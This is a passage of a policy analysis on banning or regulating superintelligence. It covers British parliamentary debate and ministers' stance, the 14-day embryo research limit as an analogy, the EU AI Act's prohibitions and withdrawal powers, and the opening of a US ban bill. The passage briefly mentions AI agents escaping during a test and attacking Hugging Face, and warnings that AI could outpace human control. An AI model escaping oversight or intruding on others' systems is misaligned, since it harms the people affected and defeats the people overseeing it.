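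Markham also worried that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first. Sobel has since answered that a superintelligence would threaten whichever country built it, rather than being a weapon that country could use. They disagree about whether anyone could control such a system. Markham would be right to fear a British ban if its makers could control it, because building it first would then be a great advantage. Otherwise there would be nothing to gain from being first, although a British ban would still not stop anyone else from building one.

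Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, opposed any attempt to suppress superintelligence, arguing that inquiry and discovery are deeply ingrained in human beings. He thought the real question was how to regulate it, and doubted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could do this. Lord Patel, who also thought moratoriums would not work, stressed the potential benefits for medicine and energy research. Clement-Jones replied that regulating how people use a technology fails once the technology is more intelligent than the regulator. Supporters of a ban can say that most of these benefits would come from AI well short of superintelligence, but this depends on how tightly the law restricts precursors.

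Hunt was asking for less than Sobel's bill would impose. The following month, he wrote in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that work should stop until scientists agree that it can proceed safely and the public supports it. Sobel's draft contains no such condition, so Parliament would have to repeal the ban to lift it.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She said that existing regulators would continue to regulate AI where people use it, that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that she could not speculate about legislation. She described Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI as "the way that will keep us safest of all", treating competitiveness as a form of safety rather than something to be weighed against it. The programmes she listed included more than £500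 million for British AI companies and £15 million for alignment research, a figure that excludes the institute's own budget.

### What changed in the government's position

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Sobel noted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). No bill followed. When a peer asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to the Regulating for Growth Bill, according to Westminster Brief.

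Ministers began to speak differently after Burnham took office that month and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. In December 2025 Narayan had told Parliament only that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", in a written answer on Parallel Parliament. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that Britain was entering the age of superintelligence and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, but this request was not legally binding.

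Ministers offered to strengthen only one piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Sobel had already tried to add a "kill switch" to the bill that would let ministers shut down data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency, and peers proposed similar amendments. The government refused. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the country cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere, according to Mondaq.

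This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks a British switch could stop a foreign developer, but it does not properly answer the case Sobel wrote his amendment for, in which the dangerous system is running in a British data centre and cutting the power might work.

On 30 November Burnham went further than any of his ministers when he read a letter from the AI Security Institute to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham also told the MPs that attackers had used AI tools against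 the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) summarised his four principles for it as human control with the ability to intervene when AI goes wrong, transparency about risks, independent verification of developers' safety work, and wide benefits. None of them is a ban. The first also fits badly with the refusal of the kill switch, which would have given ministers a legal power to intervene in Britain.

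By December the government had accepted much of Sobel's account of the danger but almost none of the proposed remedy. It still had no AI bill, and the AI Security Institute still depended on the consent of companies and the US government. Mondaq noted that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the institute before release. The White House had barred British access to the latest American models, and lifted the ban only after Narayan lobbied against it.

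The government also kept making the argument from competition. Asked in early December about the risk of human extinction, Narayan said "I'm incredibly worried about it", but added that in the long term Britain could reduce the risks only by building the technology itself, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. Lloyd had made much the same case in January, before the summer's break-ins. Mondaq does not expect the next King's Speech, the usual occasion for announcing an AI bill, before late 2027. Ministers could introduce a bill sooner, because a government may bring in bills that the speech did not mention.

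## The 14-day limit on embryo research

Since 1991, scientists in Britain have risked ten years in prison for keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Successive governments wanted the field to prosper, and most of its scientists came to support the limit. When Lord Hunt called for a moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, he cited the limit as a case of a country settling a moral question before the technology arrived. He also called it the source of a "national competitive advantage", according to Parallel Parliament. Three days earlier, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding had asked ministers for an inquiry into superintelligence. Hansard records that the minister, Baroness Lloyd, praised the AI Security Institute's research but did not take up the idea.

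### The Warnock committee

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in July 1978. Four years later the government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider what the law should allow. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist. The committee presented its conclusions in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

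The committee declined to say when a human life begins and asked how people ought to treat an embryo. It doubted that anyone could calculate the harms and benefits of embryo research, and thought even a perfect calculation would not settle the matter, because some procedures might be unacceptable whatever good they did. People wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed". This reasoning differs from the precautionary principle, which concerns unproven harm, because the committee did not suppose that a 15-day-old embryo would endanger anyone.

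The Warnock Committee's 16 members disagreed about which embryo research to allow. Three opposed all of it, and four more would have allowed it only on embryos left over from fertility treatment. A majority of only nine recommended permitting research on any IVF embryo, including those created for the purpose, arguing that IVF itself could not have advanced without embryo research. They proposed that scientists should need a licence from an independent authority with a lay chair, that unlicensed work should be a crime, and that no embryo should be kept alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

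### Why 14 days

The committee accepted that development is continuous and that there is no single biological point at which research should stop. It had several proposals to choose from. Some groups wanted research to stop when the embryo begins to attach to the womb, on about the sixth day. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians preferred to stop when attachment is complete, at 11 to 13 days. The British Medical Association suggested 14 days, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17, when early neural development begins. A limit based on the capacity to feel pain would have fallen a few days, as a safety margin, before the tube that becomes the spinal cord starts to close on day 22 or 23.

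The committee chose 14 days because of the primitive streak, a heaping-up of cells that appears on the fourteenth or fifteenth day and is the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper. Its appearance also marks the last stage at which an embryo can become identical twins, so the committee took it as the start of an individual's development. A limit of 13 days would have served almost as well, but the rule needed to be precise. In BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Warnock defends the number because "everyone can count up to 14".

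The limit placed almost no restriction on scientists' work at the time. Hunt told the Lords that embryos could then survive for only two days in the laboratory. Two days was roughly how long clinics kept embryos before returning them to the womb, but researchers had kept a few alive for about nine days. Even nine days was within the limit, so scientists could still do everything they knew how to do.

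### From a near-ban to a licence

Parliament almost prohibited the research altogether. In February 1985 the Commons voted 238 to 66 to give a second reading to a bill from Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP. The bill would have made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body except to help a particular woman have a child. Like Sobel's bill on superintelligence, it was a private member's bill and depended on scarce debating time. Its opponents used up that time, at one point by prolonging a debate on the date of a by-election.

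The vote frightened researchers into organising. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' college set up a voluntary licensing authority, which inspected laboratories and applied the committee's limits before any law required them. Scientists and patients also founded a campaign group, Progress. When the government brought in its own bill, ministers stayed neutral and let MPs choose between two clauses, one banning research and the other allowing it for up to 14 days. In April 1990 MPs chose to allow research, by 364 votes to 193. Days earlier, a team including Robert Winston, now a Labour peer, had reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease. The technique, which the Warnock committee had thought was a long way off, gave MPs a concrete benefit to weigh against their doubts.

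Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, unlicensed work on embryos carries up to two years in prison. Keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears carries up to ten years, and no licence can authorise it. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, not counting time spent frozen, so a court needs no expert evidence that it has appeared in an embryo kept for 15 days. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began work in 1991 as the first regulator of its kind in the world, according to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026).

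The fixed limit made the regulator's work manageable. The HFEA has to judge whether a project needs human embryos and whether the donors have consented, but it doesn't have to decide how old the embryos may be. Scientists know that licensed work on day 10 is lawful, even if campaigners or newspapers object. The limit also addressed a public fear, raised in evidence to the committee, that scientists would one day grow a baby entirely in the laboratory. The committee thought this was a long way off, and noted that a 14-day limit would prevent it anyway.

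It is harder to show that the public was reassured. Parliament revised the Act in 2008 without moving the limit, which suggests the compromise was stable. Hansard (2026) records Baroness Nargund telling the Lords in June that regulation had helped to maintain public trust, but she sits on the HFEA's board.

### Testing the claim of competitive advantage

Most jurisdictions that permit embryo research have adopted the limit, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical questions in biology and medicine. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, said in the June debate that its model of regulation was widely admired abroad. Winston, who has spent his career in the field, said in the same debate that specialists in other countries "laugh at the idea of the HFEA". He said that his colleague Kate Hardy, one of the best embryologists in Europe, had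 given up embryo research after a hostile inspection. He was criticising the inspectors rather than the 14-day limit, but inspections are part of a licensing system.

Britain's fertility clinics treated just over 6,000 IVF patients in 1991 and more than 52,000 in 2023, and the birth rate for each fresh embryo transferred rose from 8 to 31 per cent, according to the HFEA. This is weak evidence for Hunt's claim, because IVF also grew in countries with quite different laws, and because clinics transfer embryos to the womb within about a week, so the 14-day limit doesn't affect treatment.

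In the same year as the British Act, Germany banned using an embryo for anything except its own preservation, which shut its scientists out of embryo research. The United States has no federal limit, but since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. British scientists had both legal certainty and public money. Yet of the two teams that first grew embryos to nearly 14 days, one was in Cambridge and the other in New York, so any British lead was modest.

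Britain's advantage came from what the Act allowed. Scientists accepted the limit in return for permission to do the research, knowing after the 1985 vote that they might otherwise face a total ban. This is a good argument for offering a limit to a field whose freedom is in danger, but it does not show that a prohibition helps a field that is already free to do as it likes.

### When the limit began to bind

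In 2016 the Cambridge and New York teams kept embryos alive for up to 13 days, and some commentators began to ask for a longer limit, according to BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*. Before then, the embryos would have died anyway, but researchers have since been destroying them because the law requires it. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, took research beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work. It proposed no new time limit, and asked for public discussion and a special review of each project. The change had no effect on British law.

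The HFEA recommended a limit of 28 days in 2024. Its board considered the objection that scientists should first do more with the days they already have, but the HFEA says it decided on balance for an extension. Supporters hope to learn why early miscarriages happen and how heart defects and spina bifida arise, according to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?*. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the 1985 campaign, says the present limit discourages even projects that would only approach 14 days. This is a drawback of criminal penalties, since a cautious scientist will stop well short of a limit that carries a prison sentence.

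A limit of 28 days would be later than any the Warnock committee discussed in detail, including the 22 or 23 days based on the argument from pain. Its supporters would have to show that an embryo whose nervous system has begun to form cannot yet feel anything, and give a new reason for stopping at 28 days. In the June debate, the Bishop of Chelmsford opposed any extension because she thinks an embryo's moral status depends on its becoming an individual.

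Ministers have not acted on the recommendation. In Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025), the health minister Baroness Merron says the government has no plans to extend the limit, and in June 2026 another minister told the Lords that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session. Hunt praised the Act for making Britain competitive, but the Nuffield Council now warns that failure to update it could erode the country's "competitive edge". The council was due to publish its review of the limit in autumn 2026, but does not appear to have done so by early December.

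The Netherlands kept its 14-day limit when it loosened its law on embryo research this autumn. On 10 November the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, and the new law lets them keep these embryos for up to 14 days, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

The regulator wants a looser limit, but only Parliament can change the Act. The Financial Conduct Authority, by contrast, was able to lift its own ban on crypto notes after less than five years. Deech wants to let ministers extend the embryo limit by statutory instrument, a quicker form of legislation that Parliament can reject but normally cannot amend. That would help the law keep up with science, but it would also make it easier for people in the field to get rid of the limit by lobbying.

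Scientists can now study early development by growing stem cells into structures that resemble embryos. The Act does not cover these structures, which in Britain are subject only to a voluntary code. Australia regulates them as embryos, which the Nuffield Council says has effectively halted the research there. Legislators who define a forbidden thing by how it is made will have to decide whether to extend the law whenever someone finds another way to make something similar.

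### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest AI equivalent to the 14-day limit is a compute threshold. But embryos develop on a nearly fixed schedule, so 14 days corresponds closely to a stage of development, while models trained with 10^26 operations can differ greatly in ability. No known event in training corresponds to the primitive streak. Sobel's bill uses no numerical threshold.

Hunt is right that it is easier to forbid what nobody can yet do. The Warnock limit let scientists continue all their current work, and did not constrain them until about 26 years after Parliament enacted it. A ban on superintelligence alone might disrupt as little at first. The restrictions on precursors in Sobel's bill would apply to work that companies are doing now, so for them the bill would be more like a five-day limit on embryo research.

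Few laboratories work on human embryos, and the embryos come from clinics that already need a licence. The most advanced AI also comes from a few companies, but a developer can copy a finished model, unlike an embryo, and send it abroad. Britain also had a voluntary licensing scheme for embryo research five years before the 1990 Act. For AI it has only the AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' consent and does not issue licences.

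The comparison with AI is weakest on rivalry, because no army wants 15-day-old embryos and no company was waiting to sell them. The Warnock committee advised Britain to make its own rules before seeking international agreement. This was sensible because the committee objected to the research itself, so the British limit still achieves its purpose in Britain if another country allows research to 28 days. But a dangerous AI system built abroad could harm people in Britain even if British law prohibited building it.

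AI companies also have less reason to accept a limit than embryologists did. Powell's bill won a majority of 172 at its second reading, and scientists who might have resisted regulation began to ask for it. Sobel's bill has not had a vote. Unless a total ban looks likely to pass, a developer already free to build gains no new legal permission by agreeing to a limit.

There is also less time to regulate AI. Nine years passed between Warnock's appointment and the opening of the HFEA. In the January debate, Lord Clement-Jones said that many experts expected superintelligence within five to ten years, and that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach for AI eight years earlier. An inquiry that began now and kept to Warnock's timetable would produce a working regulator in 2035.

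## The European Union's AI Act: prohibitions already in force

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed binding prohibitions on some uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The Act is a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026 it has also let the European Commission, the EU's executive, tell a company to take a general-purpose model off the European market. The prohibitions and this power both concern what companies sell and what people use. A company that is still building a model has few duties under the Act, and the Commission has not proposed a ban on development, although its president wants the leading companies to slow down.

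### The ten prohibited practices

Article 5 originally listed eight practices, and an amending law added two more in July 2026. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits:

1. manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques in a way that is likely to cause significant harm
2. exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect
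3. generating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (new)
4. generating child sexual abuse material (new)
5. scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or treatment in an unrelated setting
6. predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
7. building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras
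8. inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
9. sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
10. identifying people in public places by live facial recognition or similar means for law enforcement, with exceptions.

Many of these bans have conditions. Police may still use live facial recognition to search for abduction victims, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes, if national law allows it. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

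None of the bans depends on how capable a system is. Article 5 does not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless somebody uses or sells it for one of the listed practices.

The bans applied for eighteen months before general enforcement began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission announced that enforcement of the prohibitions would start on 2 August 2026. No fine for breaching one of the original eight bans seems to have made the news.

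The two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. EU lawmakers acted after international outrage over nonconsensual nude images created by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping "nudification" apps off their services, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The Commission made these requests under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, and is consulting until 8 January 2027 on guidelines for applying the bans.

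The provider of an image generator, meaning the company that puts it on the market, breaches the new bans if the system's purpose is to produce such images. It also breaches them if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them. The possibility of misuse alone does not make a general image generator illegal. Legislators could write a similar rule banning companies from releasing models that can hack or help to make weapons without reliable safeguards on those models. That would still be a ban on release rather than on training.

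Member states disagreed about adding bans to a law meant to simplify the Act. In comments that the Council of the EU circulated, Ireland supported a ban on such images, while Finland opposed any new prohibition that might delay the rest of the law. The bans passed anyway, probably because the victims were easy to identify and few companies wanted to defend the product, advantages that a ban on superintelligence would lack.

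### Development stays outside the Act

Article 2 excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research and those for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A company could therefore build software that reads pupils' emotions and test it in its own laboratory, but it would break the law if it sold the software to a school for that purpose. Sobel's draft, by contrast, would make development itself a crime.

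The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data on a system. It is unclear whether the definition would include an accident such as the attack on Hugging Face in July. A regulator could argue that a test is no longer laboratory work once it reaches other people's computers. OpenAI could answer that it meant to keep the agents isolated, and that the definition describes planned trials.

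### Duties on the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include those behind chatbots. Under Commission guidelines, a model that generates language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

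Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop work at the same figure, but in the EU it only triggers duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
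- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

They must address risks including loss of control, cyber offence and biological weapons, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

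The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact justify this, and it can change the figure without a new Act. This partly answers the usual objection that better training techniques make compute thresholds out of date.

Some of these duties begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which could happen during training. The Commission may therefore know that a company is building a very powerful model, but the Act gives it no express power to stop the training.

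The duty to report incidents may also be narrower than it seems. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights. An intrusion that does no damage, as Google described its own, might not qualify, even though a regulator could learn a good deal about the model from it.

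### Taking a model off the market

Article 93 gives the European Commission its strongest power over models. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no separate condition for a withdrawal or recall, but a court would probably expect the Commission to show that a milder measure would not have been enough.

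A withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new users, while a recall also takes it away from those who have it. The Act defines both terms for AI systems, not models. A recall would do little about a model that the public had been allowed to download, because copies would remain on computers the developer does not control.

The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores one can be fined. American halt powers would require stricter findings, such as imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act.

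The European Commission has been able to use Article 93 since 2 August 2026, but does not appear to have done so by early December. It described technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" in an official answer about its new powers, and said it might use formal powers where discussions were not enough. Such discussions are quicker than a legal dispute, but they depend on companies being candid about their models.

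### Which fine applies

Reports about the AI Act quote maximum fines of both 3 per cent and 7 per cent of turnover because the two figures apply to different breaches. The Brussels Times gives 7 per cent for the prohibited practices, and the European Commission's *Article 101* sets 3 per cent for providers of general-purpose models.

| Breach | Maximum fine for a large company | Who can impose it |
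|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Breach of the rules on general-purpose models, including ignoring a request for information or an order to withdraw a model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The Commission |

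The AI Office supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities supervise the rest.

A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion for selling a nudification app and up to €3 billion for refusing to withdraw a model that the Commission thought people could lose control of. The smaller fine applies to the much larger danger, perhaps because the legislators saw the model rules as a matter of compliance and the bans as a matter of rights. A company that expected to earn more than 3 per cent of its turnover from a model in Europe might prefer to pay the fine, although the Commission could presumably fine it again. Sobel's draft sets a higher maximum fine and adds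 prison sentences.

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach, and must first send the provider preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. Other reports give dates as late as 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests. The earlier date is more plausible because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

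Many headlines linked the requests to the summer's hacking incidents, and Borak wrote that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked the developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to the more than 30 companies, which had not published summaries of their training data or joined the AI Office's informal discussions. If Mondaq is right, the figure of 30 reflects the Commission's concern about copyright and transparency more than its concern about dangerous models.

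OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the results could support a measure under Article 93.

### Could EU law support a ban on development?

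The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The AI Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules to make the internal market work. Accordingly, Article 1 of the Act says its purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and "supporting innovation". The Act therefore has a mandate to support innovation as well as prohibit certain AI practices.

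The Court of Justice has ruled both for and against bans based on this power. In 2000 it annulled a directive that prohibited most tobacco advertising, because the EU has no general power to regulate the market. But in 2004 it upheld a ban on selling snus, a tobacco product that users place under the lip. Member states had begun to adopt different rules on snus, and the court accepted that a common rule could prohibit a product altogether. By this reasoning, the EU could probably forbid the sale of superintelligence.

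A ban on building advanced AI would be harder to defend than a ban on selling it, because training a model is not a sale. Supporters could argue that if only some countries banned development, companies would move to the others and distort competition. A definition like Sobel's, based on threats to the armed forces and intelligence services, would create another difficulty, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

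Any ban would also have to be proportionate, which means suitable for its aim and no stricter than necessary. Opponents would say that evaluations and withdrawals from the market achieve the same aim with less restriction. Supporters could reply that a model may cause harm before anyone sells it, so a sales rule would come too late. Their best evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

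### The precautionary principle in the Pfizer case

The EU's treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment, but its courts apply it to public health and other risks too. The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, which the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, decided in 2002.

Farmers added antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council, where the member states' ministers vote, withdrew its approval for four of them, including Pfizer's virginiamycin. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that related human medicines would stop working. Pfizer sued and lost, although the EU's own scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

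The court held that the EU's institutions may act before a harm has occurred or scientists have fully proved the risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The best scientific data available at the time must adequately support their view of the risk. They may depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight, because elected politicians rather than experts are responsible for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The court also held that public health takes precedence over economic considerations, so Pfizer's losses did not make the ban unlawful.

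The judgment partly answers the question of which imaginable disasters can justify a restriction. It requires evidence but not a probability, so regulators need not work out the Δp of a cost-benefit calculation. For virginiamycin, scientists had found resistant bacteria and could explain how resistance might spread, but did not know how much harm would follow.

Restrictions on releasing models that hack other companies would probably pass this test, because the incidents of 2026 are on record. A ban based on the risk of human extinction would be more open to challenge. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the case for a ban relies on extrapolating from weaker systems and on the judgement of experts who disagree. But courts give EU legislators wide discretion in complex technical matters, and might accept a thorough scientific assessment. The Commission said in its 2000 guidance on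 the precautionary principle that precautionary measures should remain open to review as the science develops. A moratorium would fit that guidance better than a permanent ban.

### Competitiveness and the digital omnibus

The EU was bringing the AI Act into effect amid concern about its economy. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*, a report the Commission had requested. He argued that regulation was holding European technology companies back. He gave the 10^25 threshold as an example of the EU's precautionary approach, noting that some leading models already exceeded it. A year later he asked for a pause in the Act's next stage, the rules for high-risk systems, until its drawbacks were clearer.

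In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a law to amend the Act. In the proposal, it said it was committed to an "innovation-friendly implementation". Its official reason for the amendments was that consultations had revealed practical difficulties. Soares and Jahangir (2026) reported in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* that Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, saw the omnibus as deregulation in league with the technology industry.

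Parliament adopted the omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council endorsed it on 29 June, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. High-risk systems include those that employers, schools, lenders and police use to make decisions about people, and safety components in products such as machinery. The main changes were:

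- The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit will apply from December 2027, a delay of 16 months.
- The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2028, a delay of 12 months.
- Member states have until August 2027 to set up a regulatory sandbox for testing AI.
- The AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement.
- Article 5 gained its two new prohibitions.

The EU's digital omnibus on AI weakened the duty on AI literacy, which had applied since February 2025. Companies had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support staff in learning about it. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore slightly too generous in saying that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

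The omnibus did not repeal any of the original bans or change the 10^25 threshold that Draghi had criticised. Pressure for competitiveness mainly delayed expensive duties that had not yet taken effect and would have affected many ordinary businesses. The bans cost most companies little, and the model rules apply to a small number of developers, most of them American.

### Why the Commission wants a slower frontier but no ban

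Von der Leyen gave her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, days after the heads of the leading companies had called for slower AI development. She said that models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible", and treated recent escapes by AI agents as a sign that worse would follow. She offered to work with Canada, Britain and other countries on evaluating models and on early warning of dangers. She also said she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, but gave no date, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*.

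Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed her directness. But he told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and a plan for dealing with a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Article 93 might supply part of that plan if a company wanted to sell the system in Europe, but it would not apply while the company was still building it.

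Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, seems to think the existing law is enough. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as saying that Europe regulates in advance while American protections often come through court cases. According to cash.ch, she also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That remark was about selling AI, which the Act covers, and she did not extend it to development.

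The Commission has not explained why it stopped short of a development ban, but several reasons are apparent. The first is that most leading developers are outside Europe. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptical members of the European Parliament made this point after the speech. An EU ban would stop European companies from building frontier models, but not American ones. The EU's power over American companies comes from their wish to sell to Europeans, and the Act already uses that power.

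New legislation would also take time and political effort. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it more than three years later. Even the omnibus, which had a deadline, took almost eight months. Stan reports that in September the Trump administration was pressing other governments to create no new AI rules or regulators. A voluntary slowdown that American companies had already asked for was much easier to support.

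Slower frontier development suits the Commission's economic plans better than a ban does. Von der Leyen said that Europe need not develop frontier technology to draw "the greatest value from it". She wants AI in factories, hospitals, farming, transport and defence, and more computing power so that Europe has capabilities of its own. If Europe gains mainly by using models, a slower race between American companies does it little harm and gives its own companies time to catch up. A development ban would be harder to reconcile with the promise of more computing power.

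The same plans may make the Commission reluctant to use Article 93. The more that hospitals and factories in Europe rely on a model, the more its withdrawal would disrupt them, and the stronger the evidence of danger officials will want before requesting it.

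## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would ban companies from building certain AI systems, a step the EU has avoided. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to *Congress*, a Food & Water Watch petition supporting it. Like Sobel's bill in Britain, it would make developing superintelligence a crime and restrict precursors, but a new government department would enforce it instead of an existing minister.

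### What the bill would forbid

The permanent ban would stop anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors' release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds "human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

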